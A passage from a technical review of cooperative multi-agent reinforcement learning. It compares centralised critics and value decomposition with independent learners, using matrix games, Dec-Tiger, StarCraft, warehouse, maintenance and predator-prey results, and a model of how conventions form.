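A separate learner in the row role therefore drifts towards row 3. The column agent's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it also drifts towards its third action. This drift makes the first action even less attractive, because that action does well only when the partner also picks its first action. If the column agent splits its other choices evenly, it must pick column 1 more than 61% of the time for row 1 to beat row 3.

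The pair can improve on 5. Once the column agent mostly picks column 3, the row agent can earn 6 by switching to row 2, and the column agent can then earn 7 by switching to column 2. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path and stopped at 7. If only one agent then switched to its first action, the reward would fall to −30, so the agents must both switch at once to reach 11.

Matignon and colleagues call the outcome with a reward of 11 a shadowed equilibrium. An agent that deviates from it alone can receive −30, while a lone deviation from the safe pair, row 3 and column 3, gives 0 at worst. The safe pair therefore looks much better while partners are experimenting.

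A single controller avoids this difficulty because it can try all nine joint actions, store a value for each and pick the one with the largest value. This is a strong argument for central control, but in CTDE methods each agent still chooses its own action, and separate learners have other ways to reach the payoff of 11.

### Optimistic separate learners

The averages mislead a separate learner because they include its partner's mistakes. An optimistic learner ignores most of these by raising an estimate after a good reward and never lowering it. In the climbing game, the row agent ends up with estimates of 11, 7 and 5 for its three actions, and the column agent with 11, 7 and 6. Both choose their first action without needing to know what the other did.

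Optimism is risky when the rewards themselves are random. Suppose row 2 and column 2 pay either 14 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 7. An optimistic learner keeps 14 as its estimate and chooses that action over the one that pays 11. As a compromise, hysteretic Q-learning also lowers its estimates, but with a smaller learning rate than it uses to raise them. Recursive FMQ tracks how often an action produces its best reward and is optimistic only to that extent.

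Matignon and colleagues tuned each method's exploration and measured how often two learners found the best joint action over 500 trials:

| Separate learners | Fixed rewards | Randomness in one cell | Randomness throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

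Plain Q-learning fails in the climbing game, but that doesn't show that separate learners need centralised training. The results with random rewards are a better argument for it, since a learner that can't observe its partner has trouble telling whether a low reward came from chance or from its partner's action. In addition, recursive FMQ, the most robust method here, works only in single-state games.

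### Sums and monotonic mixes on the same matrix

Value decomposition, a form of centralised training, can fail on this game in the same way. VDN's sum can't represent the matrix, because switching from row 1 to row 2 changes the payoff by −41, +37 or +6, depending on the column.

QMIX's monotonic mix can't represent this game either, because row 1 is better than row 2 in column 1 and worse in column 2. Removing row 2 and column 1 leaves a smaller game with payoffs −30, 0, 0 and 5. A monotonic mix can represent this smaller game exactly, because each agent's third action is at least as good as its alternative whatever the other agent does. A sum still can't, because switching from row 1 to row 3 gains 30 in column 2 but only 5 in column 3.

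When a method can't represent the payoffs, it fits them as well as it can. The following table shows the fits with the smallest squared error if all nine joint actions are equally common in the data. Each cell gives the true payoff, then the best sum, then the best monotonic fit:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 / −9.2 / 4.25 | −30 / −10.6 / −17.7 | 0 / 0.8 / 4.25 |
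| Row 2 | −30 / −8.6 / −17.7 | 7 / −9.9 / −17.7 | 6 / 1.4 / 4.25 |
| Row 3 | 0 / −1.2 / 4.25 | 0 / −2.6 / 0 | 5 / 8.8 / 5 |

Both fits give the highest value to the safe pair. The sum gives the best joint action a value of −9.2 instead of 11. It ranks the safe pair first because, with evenly spread data, the best-fitting sum orders the rows by their averages, which are the same numbers a separate learner would use. The monotonic fit is much closer, but it still gives the best joint action a value of 4.25 and the safe pair a value of 5.

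These numbers depend on the data. If both agents already chose their first action nearly all the time, either method would fit the 11 well and keep choosing it. Some forms of value decomposition don't have this limitation. QPLEX, for example, can in principle represent the whole matrix, because the single best cell consists of one best action for each agent.

### The same update on average

A centralised critic doesn't need to split the team's value, so it can learn all nine payoffs correctly. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proved that, with the standard update, this doesn't guarantee that the agents will find the 11. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to critics that use the state.

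Both papers compare critics that take in histories. If a centralised critic $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ and agent $i$'s separate critic $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ are both accurate, the separate estimate is the average of the centralised one over everything that agent $i$ can't observe:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big]$$

The policy update multiplies the critic's estimate by $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, which depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. Averaging over the other agents therefore leaves this factor unchanged:

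$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big]$$

The two critics give the same expected gradient. In the climbing game, the centralised critic correctly returns 11, −30 or 0 when the row agent tries row 1, depending on the column. Over many updates these average to −6.33, the same value that a separate critic would have given. In 50 runs of each method, both kinds of critic led the agents to the safe pair, while a central controller always found the 11. (The agents stopped at 5, not at the 7 that Claus and Boutilier's learners reached. One likely reason is that policy gradients become very small once a policy is nearly certain of its action.)

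The equality also means that an accurate centralised critic doesn't push the agents towards a joint policy that only a central controller could carry out.

### Using joint values to explore

The theorem concerns one way of using central information, and other ways do better. Claus and Boutilier tried one in a game where two agents get 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, and 2 if both choose their second. They lose 10 if one chooses the first and the other the third, and get 0 for any other combination. With normal exploration, joint-action learners sometimes ended up with 2. When each agent instead rated an action by the best joint value it could lead to, weighted by how likely the partner was to play the matching action, the agents reached 10 every time.

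ACPO, the chained method of Matsunaga and colleagues, changes the policy update itself. They considered a game that gives a reward of 5, 10 or 20 when the agents match on their first, second or third action, and −20 otherwise. Both agents start out choosing the first action 60% of the time, so that action has an average reward of −5, compared with −14 for the second and −12 for the third. Independent updates with a centralised critic settled on the reward of 5, as did updates in which the agents took turns, while ACPO reached 20. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that ACPO finds the best joint policy in tasks that are small enough for a table and in which every agent can observe the full state. The objection from the critic theorems therefore applies to ordinary centralised critics, not to all centralised training.

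### More information, noisier updates

Lyu and colleagues show that, if both critics are accurate, policy gradient updates from a centralised critic vary at least as much as those from a separate critic, and usually more, even though the average update is the same. The extra variance comes from the spread of $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ around its average for a given $h_i$ and $a_i$.

One source of noise in a centralised critic's signal is the partners' actions. In the Morning Game, one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka gives 1, and the other combinations give 0. If both agents choose at random, a separate critic always estimates the value of cereal as 1.5, while a centralised critic estimates it as 3 in half of the updates and 0 in the other half. Both signals favour cereal over pickles on average,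 but the centralised signal is noisier. The effect is larger in the climbing game, where the centralised estimate for row 1 has a standard deviation of about 17 around its average of −6.33.

The partners' observations are the other source of variance. In the Guess Game, each of two agents privately observes a random bit and then guesses the other's. The team gets 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if neither does and 0 otherwise. Nothing an agent observes helps it to guess, so a separate critic gives every choice a value of 0. A centralised critic receives both bits and can determine the outcome, so its estimates vary between −10, 0 and 10, with a variance of 50. All of that variation is noise to an agent that has to act on its own observation.

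This result has limited relevance to IPPO and MAPPO, because the theorem assumes that the update uses the critic's estimate of the action's value directly, whereas PPO's advantage includes the sampled reward. In the Morning Game, an agent that chooses cereal receives 3 or 0 depending on its partner's choice, whichever critic it has, so the partner's choice adds the same noise to both algorithms.

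### Critics that take in only the state

A simulator can also provide the true state, which is usually much shorter than the agents' histories. COMA popularised critics that use the state alone. Lyu and colleagues prove that such a critic can push the policies in the wrong direction on average, even if it predicts state values perfectly.

Their example is Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The team loses 2 when both agents listen, and each agent then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 85%. If both open the safe door, the team earns 20. If both open the tiger's door, it loses 50, and if they open different doors, it loses 100. Suppose each agent listens twice and then opens the door that seems safer, guessing if its two observations conflict. Each picks correctly 85% of the time, but they pick different doors 25.5% of the time, so the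 team loses 12.175 on average when they open the doors. Without discounting, the policy's expected total reward is −2 − 2 − 12.175 = −16.175.

A critic that knows only where the tiger is can't tell whether the agents have already listened. Over an episode they listen on two steps and open a door on the third. The critic therefore treats each listening step as if there were a 2/3 chance that another would follow:

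$$Q=-2+\tfrac{2}{3}Q+\tfrac{1}{3}(-12.175)\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=-18.175$$

The error of 2 is small at the start but grows once the agents have information. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door earns 19.93 on average. Listening once more before opening would therefore be worth about 17.9, although the paper gives 19.93 because it leaves out the penalty for listening. The state-only critic's estimate is still −18.175. This estimate leaves out the value of what the agents have learned, so it gives them no reason to listen.

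The remedy is a critic that takes in both the histories and the state. Averaging its estimates over the possible states gives back the correct history value, so the bias disappears. The theoretical price is more variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{histories and state}]\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}[\text{joint histories}]\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}[\text{own history}]$$

The bias matters little if an agent can act well on its latest observation. In StarCraft, agents observe nearby units, and distant ones rarely affect what they should do. When Lyu and colleagues gave COMA different critics, the version with a state-only critic performed best in most StarCraft scenarios. Many papers test on benchmarks of this kind, which probably explains why the problem went largely unnoticed.

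### Critics that are easier to learn

All of these theorems assume accurate critics, which no real training run has. Lyu and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it is probably the best reason to use a centralised critic. In the Morning Game, a centralised critic needs only a few samples to learn that cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, because the reward for that combination never changes. A separate critic receives 3 or 0 for cereal and has to average them, and the correct average changes whenever the partner's policy does. Using a centralised critic moves this averaging from value learning to the policy update.

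The choice is therefore a trade-off between bias and variance. A separate critic is more likely to be wrong at any moment, while a centralised critic gives noisier updates. Theory alone can't show which problem is worse, so Lyu and colleagues ran experiments, mostly with 20 runs per method.

Separate and centralised history-based critics performed about equally well on most tasks, including StarCraft, a predator-and-prey game and small box pushing. Where they differed, the separate critics usually did better:

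- In Dec-Tiger, agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once.
- In Cleaner, agents earn rewards for visiting new cells of a maze and should split up between two paths. With a centralised critic, both took the longer path.
- In three navigation tasks where agents mainly have to avoid collisions, some runs with the centralised critic struggled to reach the best solution. The separate critics reached it reliably.
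- In Capture Target, two agents have to catch a moving target at the same time. The centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew to 12 × 12.

The Dec-Tiger result is understandable. Opening the same door without listening earns 20 half the time and −50 otherwise. The average is −15, slightly better than listening twice and then acting separately. Opening the same door is also a convention, since either door would do and each agent does best to open the one its partner opens. Better policies exist, but they require the agents to coordinate after listening, which is hard while both agents' policies are changing quickly.

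Neither kind of critic solved the problem of risky joint actions. In Move Box, two agents have to push a box together to a nearby target worth 10 or a distant one worth 100, and agents trained with either kind of critic learned to push it to the nearby one. Agents trained with a state-only critic did reach the distant target. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this critic's bias happened to move the agents out of a poor solution, which can't be relied on in other tasks.

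In 2021, Lyu and colleagues concluded that separate critics were often more robust, because stable policy updates seemed to matter more than stable value estimates. By 2024 they recommended first trying a critic that uses both histories and state on an unfamiliar task. This critic has the highest variance in theory, but it was easier to learn and usually did better than the alternatives on complicated or less observable tasks. In predator and prey, its advantage was clear later in training. The recommendation supports a form of centralised training for the practical reason that the critic's values are easier to learn. The theorems give it no advantage in coordination.

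### Practical objections

The premise that extra information is readily available during training assumes a simulator. Lyu and colleagues say that separate critics should be the default for tasks that have no simulator or where centralised training is cumbersome. Matignon and colleagues point out that robots often can't reliably observe what other robots are doing. One answer is to record each robot's experience and train centrally overnight. The recordings provide observations and actions but not the true state, and real robots can't safely explore as freely as simulated ones.

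Privacy is a problem when the robots have different owners. A centralised critic may need the observations and actions of both firms' robots, which could reveal their routes or customers. Standard MADDPG also uses every robot's policy. The firms could share less, for example by sending only action values to a common mixing network, as QMIX allows. But action values can also reveal something about a robot's situation. If the firms won't share anything, each has to train on its own data or on a simulation of the other's robots.

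Scale is a stronger objection to some forms of centralised training than to others. A critic that takes every agent's history as input needs a larger input as the team grows, and the variance in the policy updates can grow too. A state-only critic keeps its input small but risks bias. Separate critics are still affected by scale, since more partners make their targets noisier. Larger teams can even make a good centralised method more worthwhile. In tests that included warehouse robots and StarCraft, ACPO's lead over other centralised methods widened as the number of agents grew.

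Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, raise a different objection, that centralised training and reward sharing are often unrealistic as models of animals and people. People don't have access to one another's observations while they learn, and don't normally receive the average of everyone's rewards. This matters to a researcher studying how a group of people might settle on which side of the road to drive on, though an engineer who only wants robots that work can ignore it.

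Xiang and colleagues' own experiments show that this realism can reduce performance. They compared reward-sharing populations with populations of separate learners driven by intrinsic motivation, meaning rewards that an agent generates for itself, such as for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward-sharing populations did better where agents' interests partly conflicted, which Xiang and colleagues link to agents taking on specialised roles and becoming good at them. The gap was smaller where interests didn't conflict. The results are preliminary, and because they concern shared rewards, they don't show that a centralised critic would have the same benefit.

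## Comparisons of centralised and independent learners on the same task

Until 2020, most researchers treated independent learning as a weak baseline. The agents often learned unstably or settled on poor policies, as expected from the arguments about non-stationarity. But the evidence had been mixed from the start. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, Tan concluded in 1993 that agents generally gained from sharing policies or experience, but that sharing sensory information could make learning worse, for instance by enlarging the state space.

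### Independent PPO on StarCraft

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained IPPO on 16 maps. It clearly beat QMIX on three of the hardest maps, and it also beat the MAPPO results available at the time. When they gave IPPO's critics the full state, performance on hard maps fell.

They traced much of this success to PPO's clipping. Without any clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for it. They suggested that clipping prevents disastrous policy updates, which also keeps each agent's environment from changing too abruptly. If so, part of independent learning's bad reputation came from the single-agent algorithms people had used with it.

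IPPO's lead over MAPPO disappeared within a year. Yu and colleagues tuned both methods and gave MAPPO's critic a better input. The table shows median win rates on the three hard maps, after at most 10 million steps:

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% | 84% | 88% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% | 83% | 84% |

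The critic's input probably explains some of MAPPO's improvement. Yu and colleagues found that joining all the agents' observations made the input too large on maps with many agents. The game's own state is smaller but leaves out details such as which actions an agent can currently take. MAPPO did best when its critic received both global and local information. Poor results from one badly designed centralised critic are therefore weak evidence against centralised critics in general.

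MAPPO and IPPO performed almost equally well on most of the 23 maps in the 2021 study. The largest gap was on a map with 27 agents, where MAPPO won 94% of battles and IPPO won 70%.

The number of agents also mattered in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. MAPPO's critic could also see the player's own cards. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.89. With five, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04. IPPO's best five-player run reached 22.54, which means much of the gap came from runs that went badly.

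StarCraft is a poor test of whether shared information helps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the agent's identifier and the time step, so they could do little more than replay a fixed sequence of actions. These policies won as often as normal ones on some maps and had high win rates on several others. An agent that doesn't need its own observations on a map has little use for its teammates' observations either. The policies failed completely on only four maps, including the three in the table, so IPPO's results there are more informative than most. But StarCraft units can see so far that teammates already observe most of the same relevant information.

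Ellis and colleagues therefore built a new version with random teams and starting positions. In its hardest setting, only the first unit to spot an enemy is sure to see it.

### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, made the broadest of the early comparisons. They tuned nine algorithms separately for each environment and trained each one five times per task. Four of the algorithms form two pairs that differ only in the critic: IPPO and MAPPO, and IA2C and MAA2C, which are simpler actor-critic methods without PPO's clipping. The table shows the highest average reward that each reached on some of the tasks:

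| Task | IA2C (local critic) | MAA2C (central critic) | IPPO (local critic) | MAPPO (central critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 8.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 26.3 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 49.4 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 6.5 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 27.0 |
| Foraging, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
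| StarCraft, corridor | 18.6 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 |

The warehouse tasks resemble the two robots in the corridor. Each robot observes only the 3 × 3 cells around it and earns a reward only for a completed delivery. Four robots can get stuck in the narrow passages, while two rarely do. This would explain why the central critic made a large difference with four robots but little with two.

In the foraging task, agents collect food, and some items need several agents to lift them at once. An agent can do fairly well by walking to the food and trying to lift it until others arrive. In most versions, it can also see the whole grid, so a central critic adds little.

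Centralised training did not always improve results. MADDPG, COMA, VDN and QMIX learned almost nothing in the warehouse, earning rewards of about 1 or less, while MAPPO earned 49. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that these methods need more frequent rewards to train their larger networks. On StarCraft's corridor map, adding a central critic to IA2C halved its reward.

Central information also didn't solve the problem of risky joint actions. The benchmark included Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, which has two good joint actions worth 10 and a safe one worth 2. When the penalty for mismatching the good actions was 25 or more, all nine algorithms settled on the safe action and earned about 50 over 25 rounds, out of a possible 250.

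Independent Q-learning did worst among the independent methods on tasks that need close coordination. It learns from a replay buffer full of old experience, collected when its partners behaved differently. IPPO and IA2C learn only from recent experience, so they avoid most of this problem.

Later benchmarks haven't produced a general winner. *TABX* (2026), which introduces a battle simulator, found both MAPPO and IPPO strong, with IPPO ahead in three scenarios. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reports that MAPPO learned a board game faster than independent learners and earned more in the long run. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) found that the methods with the highest rewards didn't always have the fewest conflicts between agents.

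Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, showed that many methods that lead on StarCraft and simulated football can perform worse than standard ones on fully cooperative tasks. The study can't show how independent learners would have done, because all eleven algorithms it tested use centralised training.

### Maintenance systems with a near-optimal reference

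*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the best learning method is from the optimum, which a ranking of methods alone can't show. The systems it studies are small enough to make this estimate possible. Each has four components that wear out, with one agent per component. At each step an agent can do nothing, inspect or repair. Inspections are 80–90% accurate, so the agent works from a belief, meaning a probability for each possible condition of its component.

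The system works as long as at least $k$ of its four components do. With $k=4$ it is a series system, which fails as soon as one component fails. With $k=1$ it is a parallel system, the most redundant kind. The agents share the costs of inspection, repair and the risk of system failure. They also share a small charge for starting work, which gives them a reason to time it well.

As a reference, Bhustali and colleagues used SARSOP, a planning algorithm that takes in the beliefs about all four components and chooses all four actions. They define the price of decentralisation as

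$$\Delta_{\text{dec}}=\frac{C_{\text{dec}}-C^*}{C^*}\times 100\%$$

where $C_{\text{dec}}$ is the cost under the agents' policies and $C^*$ is the cost of the best central policy. SARSOP hadn't fully converged after 48 hours. In the parallel system its policy cost 50.41, while its approximate lower bound was 43.67, so the true losses could be larger than the reported ones.

They trained each method ten times and compared the best runs. The table shows how far each method's cost was above the reference, calculated from their published costs:

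| Method | Series (4 of 4) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Parallel (1 of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One controller* | | | | |
| Joint Q-learning | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Joint actor-critic | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| *All beliefs shared, separate action choices* | | | | |
| DCMAC | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| *Central training, own belief in execution* | | | | |
| IACC | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
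| MAPPO | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| QMIX | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| VDN | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| *Independent critics, own belief in execution* | | | | |
| IPPO | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| IAC | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 14.9% |

Across the seven methods in which agents choose their actions separately, the average loss rose from 0.3% in the series system to 10.3% in the parallel one. Of these, IACC, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic, had the lowest loss in the parallel system, at 6.3%. The trend also held in smaller systems, with a lower failure penalty and without the charge for starting work.

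The percentages exaggerate the trend, however, because the reference cost falls from about 748 to 50 as redundancy increases. In absolute terms, the average extra cost was 2.0 in the series system, 6.6 and 7.8 in the two middle systems, and 5.2 in the parallel system. Redundancy still made coordination harder, but the extra cost did not rise steadily with it.

The learned policies also did much better than a tuned maintenance rule with fixed inspection intervals and repair thresholds, which cost 15–39% more than the reference. Even VDN's policy for the parallel system would have looked good if it had been compared only with that rule.

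### Why redundancy makes coordination hard

Bhustali and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simpler game. Two components have failed, and each agent decides once whether to repair its own. Suppose the repairs cost 50 and 30, and a system failure costs 300. The team's rewards are then:

| Who repairs | Series system | Parallel system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −300 | −300 |
| Only agent 1 | −350 | −50 |
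| Only agent 2 | −330 | −30 |
| Both | −80 | −80 |

In both the series and the parallel system, repairing earns agent 1 an average of 100 more than doing nothing if agent 2 repairs half the time. Agent 2 likewise earns 120 more by repairing if agent 1 repairs half the time. Two learners that follow these averages will both repair, which is right for the series system but wasteful for the parallel one. Bhustali and colleagues prove that VDN makes the same mistake when it fits all four outcomes equally.

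Once both agents regularly repair in the parallel system, either could improve the reward by stopping, but the system fails if both stop. They need to settle on which one repairs, much as the corridor robots need to settle on which one changes lanes. They can settle on the wrong agent, since having only agent 1 repair is an equilibrium even though it costs 20 more than having only agent 2 repair.

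Similar patterns appeared in the more complicated four-component benchmark. In the parallel system, the reference policy maintained the two components that were cheapest to repair and let the others fail. DCMAC's best policy maintained only one, which avoids the need to coordinate repairs.

IACC's best policy maintained two components by repairing each one every five steps. The agents staggered their repairs, although they had no clock and could not observe each other. Without inspections, an agent's belief about its component worsens in the same way after each repair, so each agent could use its belief to time the next one.

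### The cost of separate training and separate action

Decentralising execution and decentralising training can each reduce performance. Comparing MAPPO with IPPO, or IACC with IAC, mainly shows the effect of decentralising training, because the two methods in each pair give agents the same information during execution but use different critics.

In the parallel system, comparing the best of ten runs for each algorithm, the centralised critic reduced the loss from 8.6% with IPPO to 7.4% with MAPPO, and from 14.9% with IAC to 6.3% with IACC. Bhustali and colleagues list the cost of every run, and the median losses calculated from these were 12.6% for MAPPO and 10.9% for IPPO, so a typical PPO run was slightly better without the centralised critic. The medians for IACC and IAC were about 10% and 31%, and two IAC runs had costs more than four times the reference. IAC learns from a replay buffer,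 so it may have the same problem with stale experience as independent Q-learning.

DCMAC helps distinguish the effect of information from the effect of choosing actions separately. Its agents can access everyone's beliefs even during execution, so in principle they could follow the same policy as a single controller. DCMAC still lost 6.8%, while joint Q-learning stayed within 2% in all ten runs. Since DCMAC's agents were not missing any information, the loss seems to come from learning to choose actions separately.

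The study can't show how much of the 10.3% loss is avoidable, because Bhustali and colleagues compared costs with that of the best central policy, not that of the best policy agents could carry out with only their own beliefs. Some of the loss is also not due to decentralisation, since in the 3-of-4 system the two single controllers lost 2.6% and 2.9%, more than the average of 2.2% for the other seven methods.

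### Predators that can hunt alone

Neural networks add errors to such comparisons. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) avoided these errors by using tables instead of networks. Two predators chase two prey on a 5 × 5 or 8 × 8 grid until they have made two captures or 200 steps have passed. A predator can capture prey alone, so teamwork is optional. The experiments covered six settings, made up of three combinations of speed, each with and without limited stamina. Each setting had ten runs on each grid, with 200,000 training episodes per run.

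The researchers compared independent Q-learning with central Q-learning, which trained one joint Q-table per team on the team's total reward. They tested all four pairings of the two methods as predators and prey. Central learning did worse in both roles. Independent learning did significantly better in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large grid. Centrally trained predators took up to 18 steps longer to catch their prey, and predators caught centrally trained prey up to 24 steps sooner.

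With the central learners, each agent chose its action by averaging the joint values over all five actions its partner might take, as if the partner moved at random. In the climbing game, this rule would keep both agents on the safe pair worth 5 forever, even if their table of joint values were perfect, while independent learners can move on to the pair worth 7. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this rule than against learning joint values.

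A variant used the same table and the same update, but each predator took its part of the best joint action. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the average capture time by 42%, from 40.8 steps to 23.7, and it helped in all ten runs. In the other small-grid settings, it made little difference or made capture slower. On the large grid, predators took 6–15% longer to catch the prey in every setting.

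Atif and colleagues also measured coordination directly, because faster captures don't prove teamwork. To count as coordinated, a pair had to capture more prey than its members' results with random partners would predict. The two predators also had to catch prey together, or approach from opposite sides, more often than random predators did.

The researchers fixed twelve predictions before measuring, including that predators would coordinate little under either method. Independent predators narrowly refuted that prediction by meeting the standard for coordination in two cases on the small grid, but the effect disappeared when the agents stopped making occasional random moves. Central predators never met the standard. The variant with the 42% improvement fell short because its predators didn't catch prey together more often than random ones. Many trained predators ended up near the same prey,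 but they mostly came from the same side, as they would if each chased the nearest prey.

These results don't show whether centralised learning helps when agents need each other to succeed. The researchers built a version of the task in which a capture requires two predators, but they didn't run it.

### A tie-breaking rule that decided the winner

The comparison had a problem on the large grid. The agents reached only about half of its 11.3 million possible states, whereas the small grid has about 280,000 states in total. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked better than tried ones. On the large grid, the top-rated action was untried in 51–82% of state visits for independent learners and 87–94% for central learners, compared with at most 27% on the small grid.

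Untried actions all have the same value, so the learner needs a tie-breaking rule to choose among them. In the usual code, independent Q-learning picks the first action on the list, which here was a move to the right, while central Q-learning picks at random. When both teams used the same learning method on the large grid, independent learning had shorter capture times in five of six settings with the usual code, but central learning had shorter times in five of six when both methods broke ties at random. On the small grid, the rule changed capture times by at most two steps.

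Capture times can also be shorter because the prey learned badly. With matched tie-breaking, central learning had the shorter times on the large grid even though it produced both worse predators and worse prey. Pairing each method's predators with the other method's prey revealed this, which would not have been visible if both teams had always used the same method.

The agents had passed a standard check by beating opponents that moved at random, so that check isn't enough. Atif and colleagues also recommend measuring how much of the state and action space the agents have tried and giving the methods the same tie-breaking rule. Exact ties are rare in neural networks, so the tie-breaking fault may not affect the larger benchmarks, but a network can also be trained on too few examples of most joint actions.

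The tie-breaking rule also made agents appear coordinated. When both predators defaulted to moving right, their moves were more closely related, but they didn't hunt together. Researchers studying conventions could mistake a shared default like this for something the agents had learned.

### Where central information pays

Information from other agents seems most useful in training when each agent can't observe or infer something that matters to its own choice. This fits the results for four warehouse robots and five Hanabi players. A central critic adds little when agents can see everything relevant or can do well without help. Two corridor robots with long-range sensors probably don't need one, but ten robots that see only one cell ahead might.

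The results are different for tasks in which the right action depends on what a partner does at the same moment. A central critic didn't fix the agents' failure in the penalty game, and sharing all beliefs didn't close DCMAC's gap in the parallel system. Choosing the joint action centrally performed much better in the parallel system and in one predator setting, but this benefit depends on having tried enough joint actions.

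These conclusions are tentative because most of the tasks differ in several ways at once. The four-robot warehouse is more crowded than the foraging grid, but its rewards are also rarer and its robots see less. A cleaner test would change only the robots' sensor range.

The independent learners in the main StarCraft and maintenance comparisons also shared networks. Papoudakis and colleagues trained their agents with and without sharing and found that sharing raised average rewards in every environment except the matrix games, especially where rewards were sparse. IPPO's good results therefore don't show that robots with separate networks would do as well. The predators with their own tables and rewards come closest to agents that learn alone, of the independent learners in these studies, but they had little need to coordinate.

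## How separate learners settle on a convention

Suppose a large group of drivers learns the driving game by trial and error, and 55% of them currently keep left. A driver who keeps left matches an oncoming stranger 55% of the time, and one who keeps right matches 45% of the time. Keeping left earns slightly more reward on average, so drivers who learn from their rewards shift towards it without needing to know what the group as a whole is doing. Once 60% keep left, its advantage has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, and the next shift is larger.

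### A small imbalance that grows

A one-line model captures this feedback. If a share $p$ of the drivers keeps left in one round, the share in the next round is

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(2p-1)}}$$

The term $2p-1$ is the payoff advantage of keeping left, $p-(1-p)$. The number $b$ measures how strongly drivers respond to that advantage. If $b$ is 0, they are equally likely to choose either side, whatever the payoffs. If it is very large, nearly all of them choose the better side. The formula applies the logit response rule to the driving game. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, describes this rule as one of two standard models of people who usually, but not always, choose their best option.

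The share of drivers keeping left changes as follows:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=1$ | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $b=4$ | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| $b=4$ | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Near the even split, each round multiplies the distance from 50% by about $b/2$. With $b=1$ the distance halves and the imbalance dies out. With $b=4$ it doubles, and the group ends up with a convention. The even split is therefore unstable whenever $b$ exceeds 2. (The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a match earned 4 and a mismatch −1, the advantage would be five times as large, and any $b$ above 0.4 would do.)

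A low $b$ means a lot of exploration, since drivers often try the side that currently looks worse. The share of drivers on the more popular side levels off at about 98% with $b=4$. With $b=2.2$ it levels off at about 75%, so a quarter of the drivers are on the wrong side at any time, and below 2 no convention forms. If an engineer starts with heavy exploration and slowly reduces it, this model predicts that the group will stay undecided for a while and then pick a side fairly quickly.

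*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for independent actor-critic learners that get a bonus for keeping their policies random. For two drivers, these equations give the same threshold. The weight on the bonus, $\eta$, corresponds to $1/b$, and once it exceeds 1/2, the coin toss becomes stable and the drivers never coordinate.

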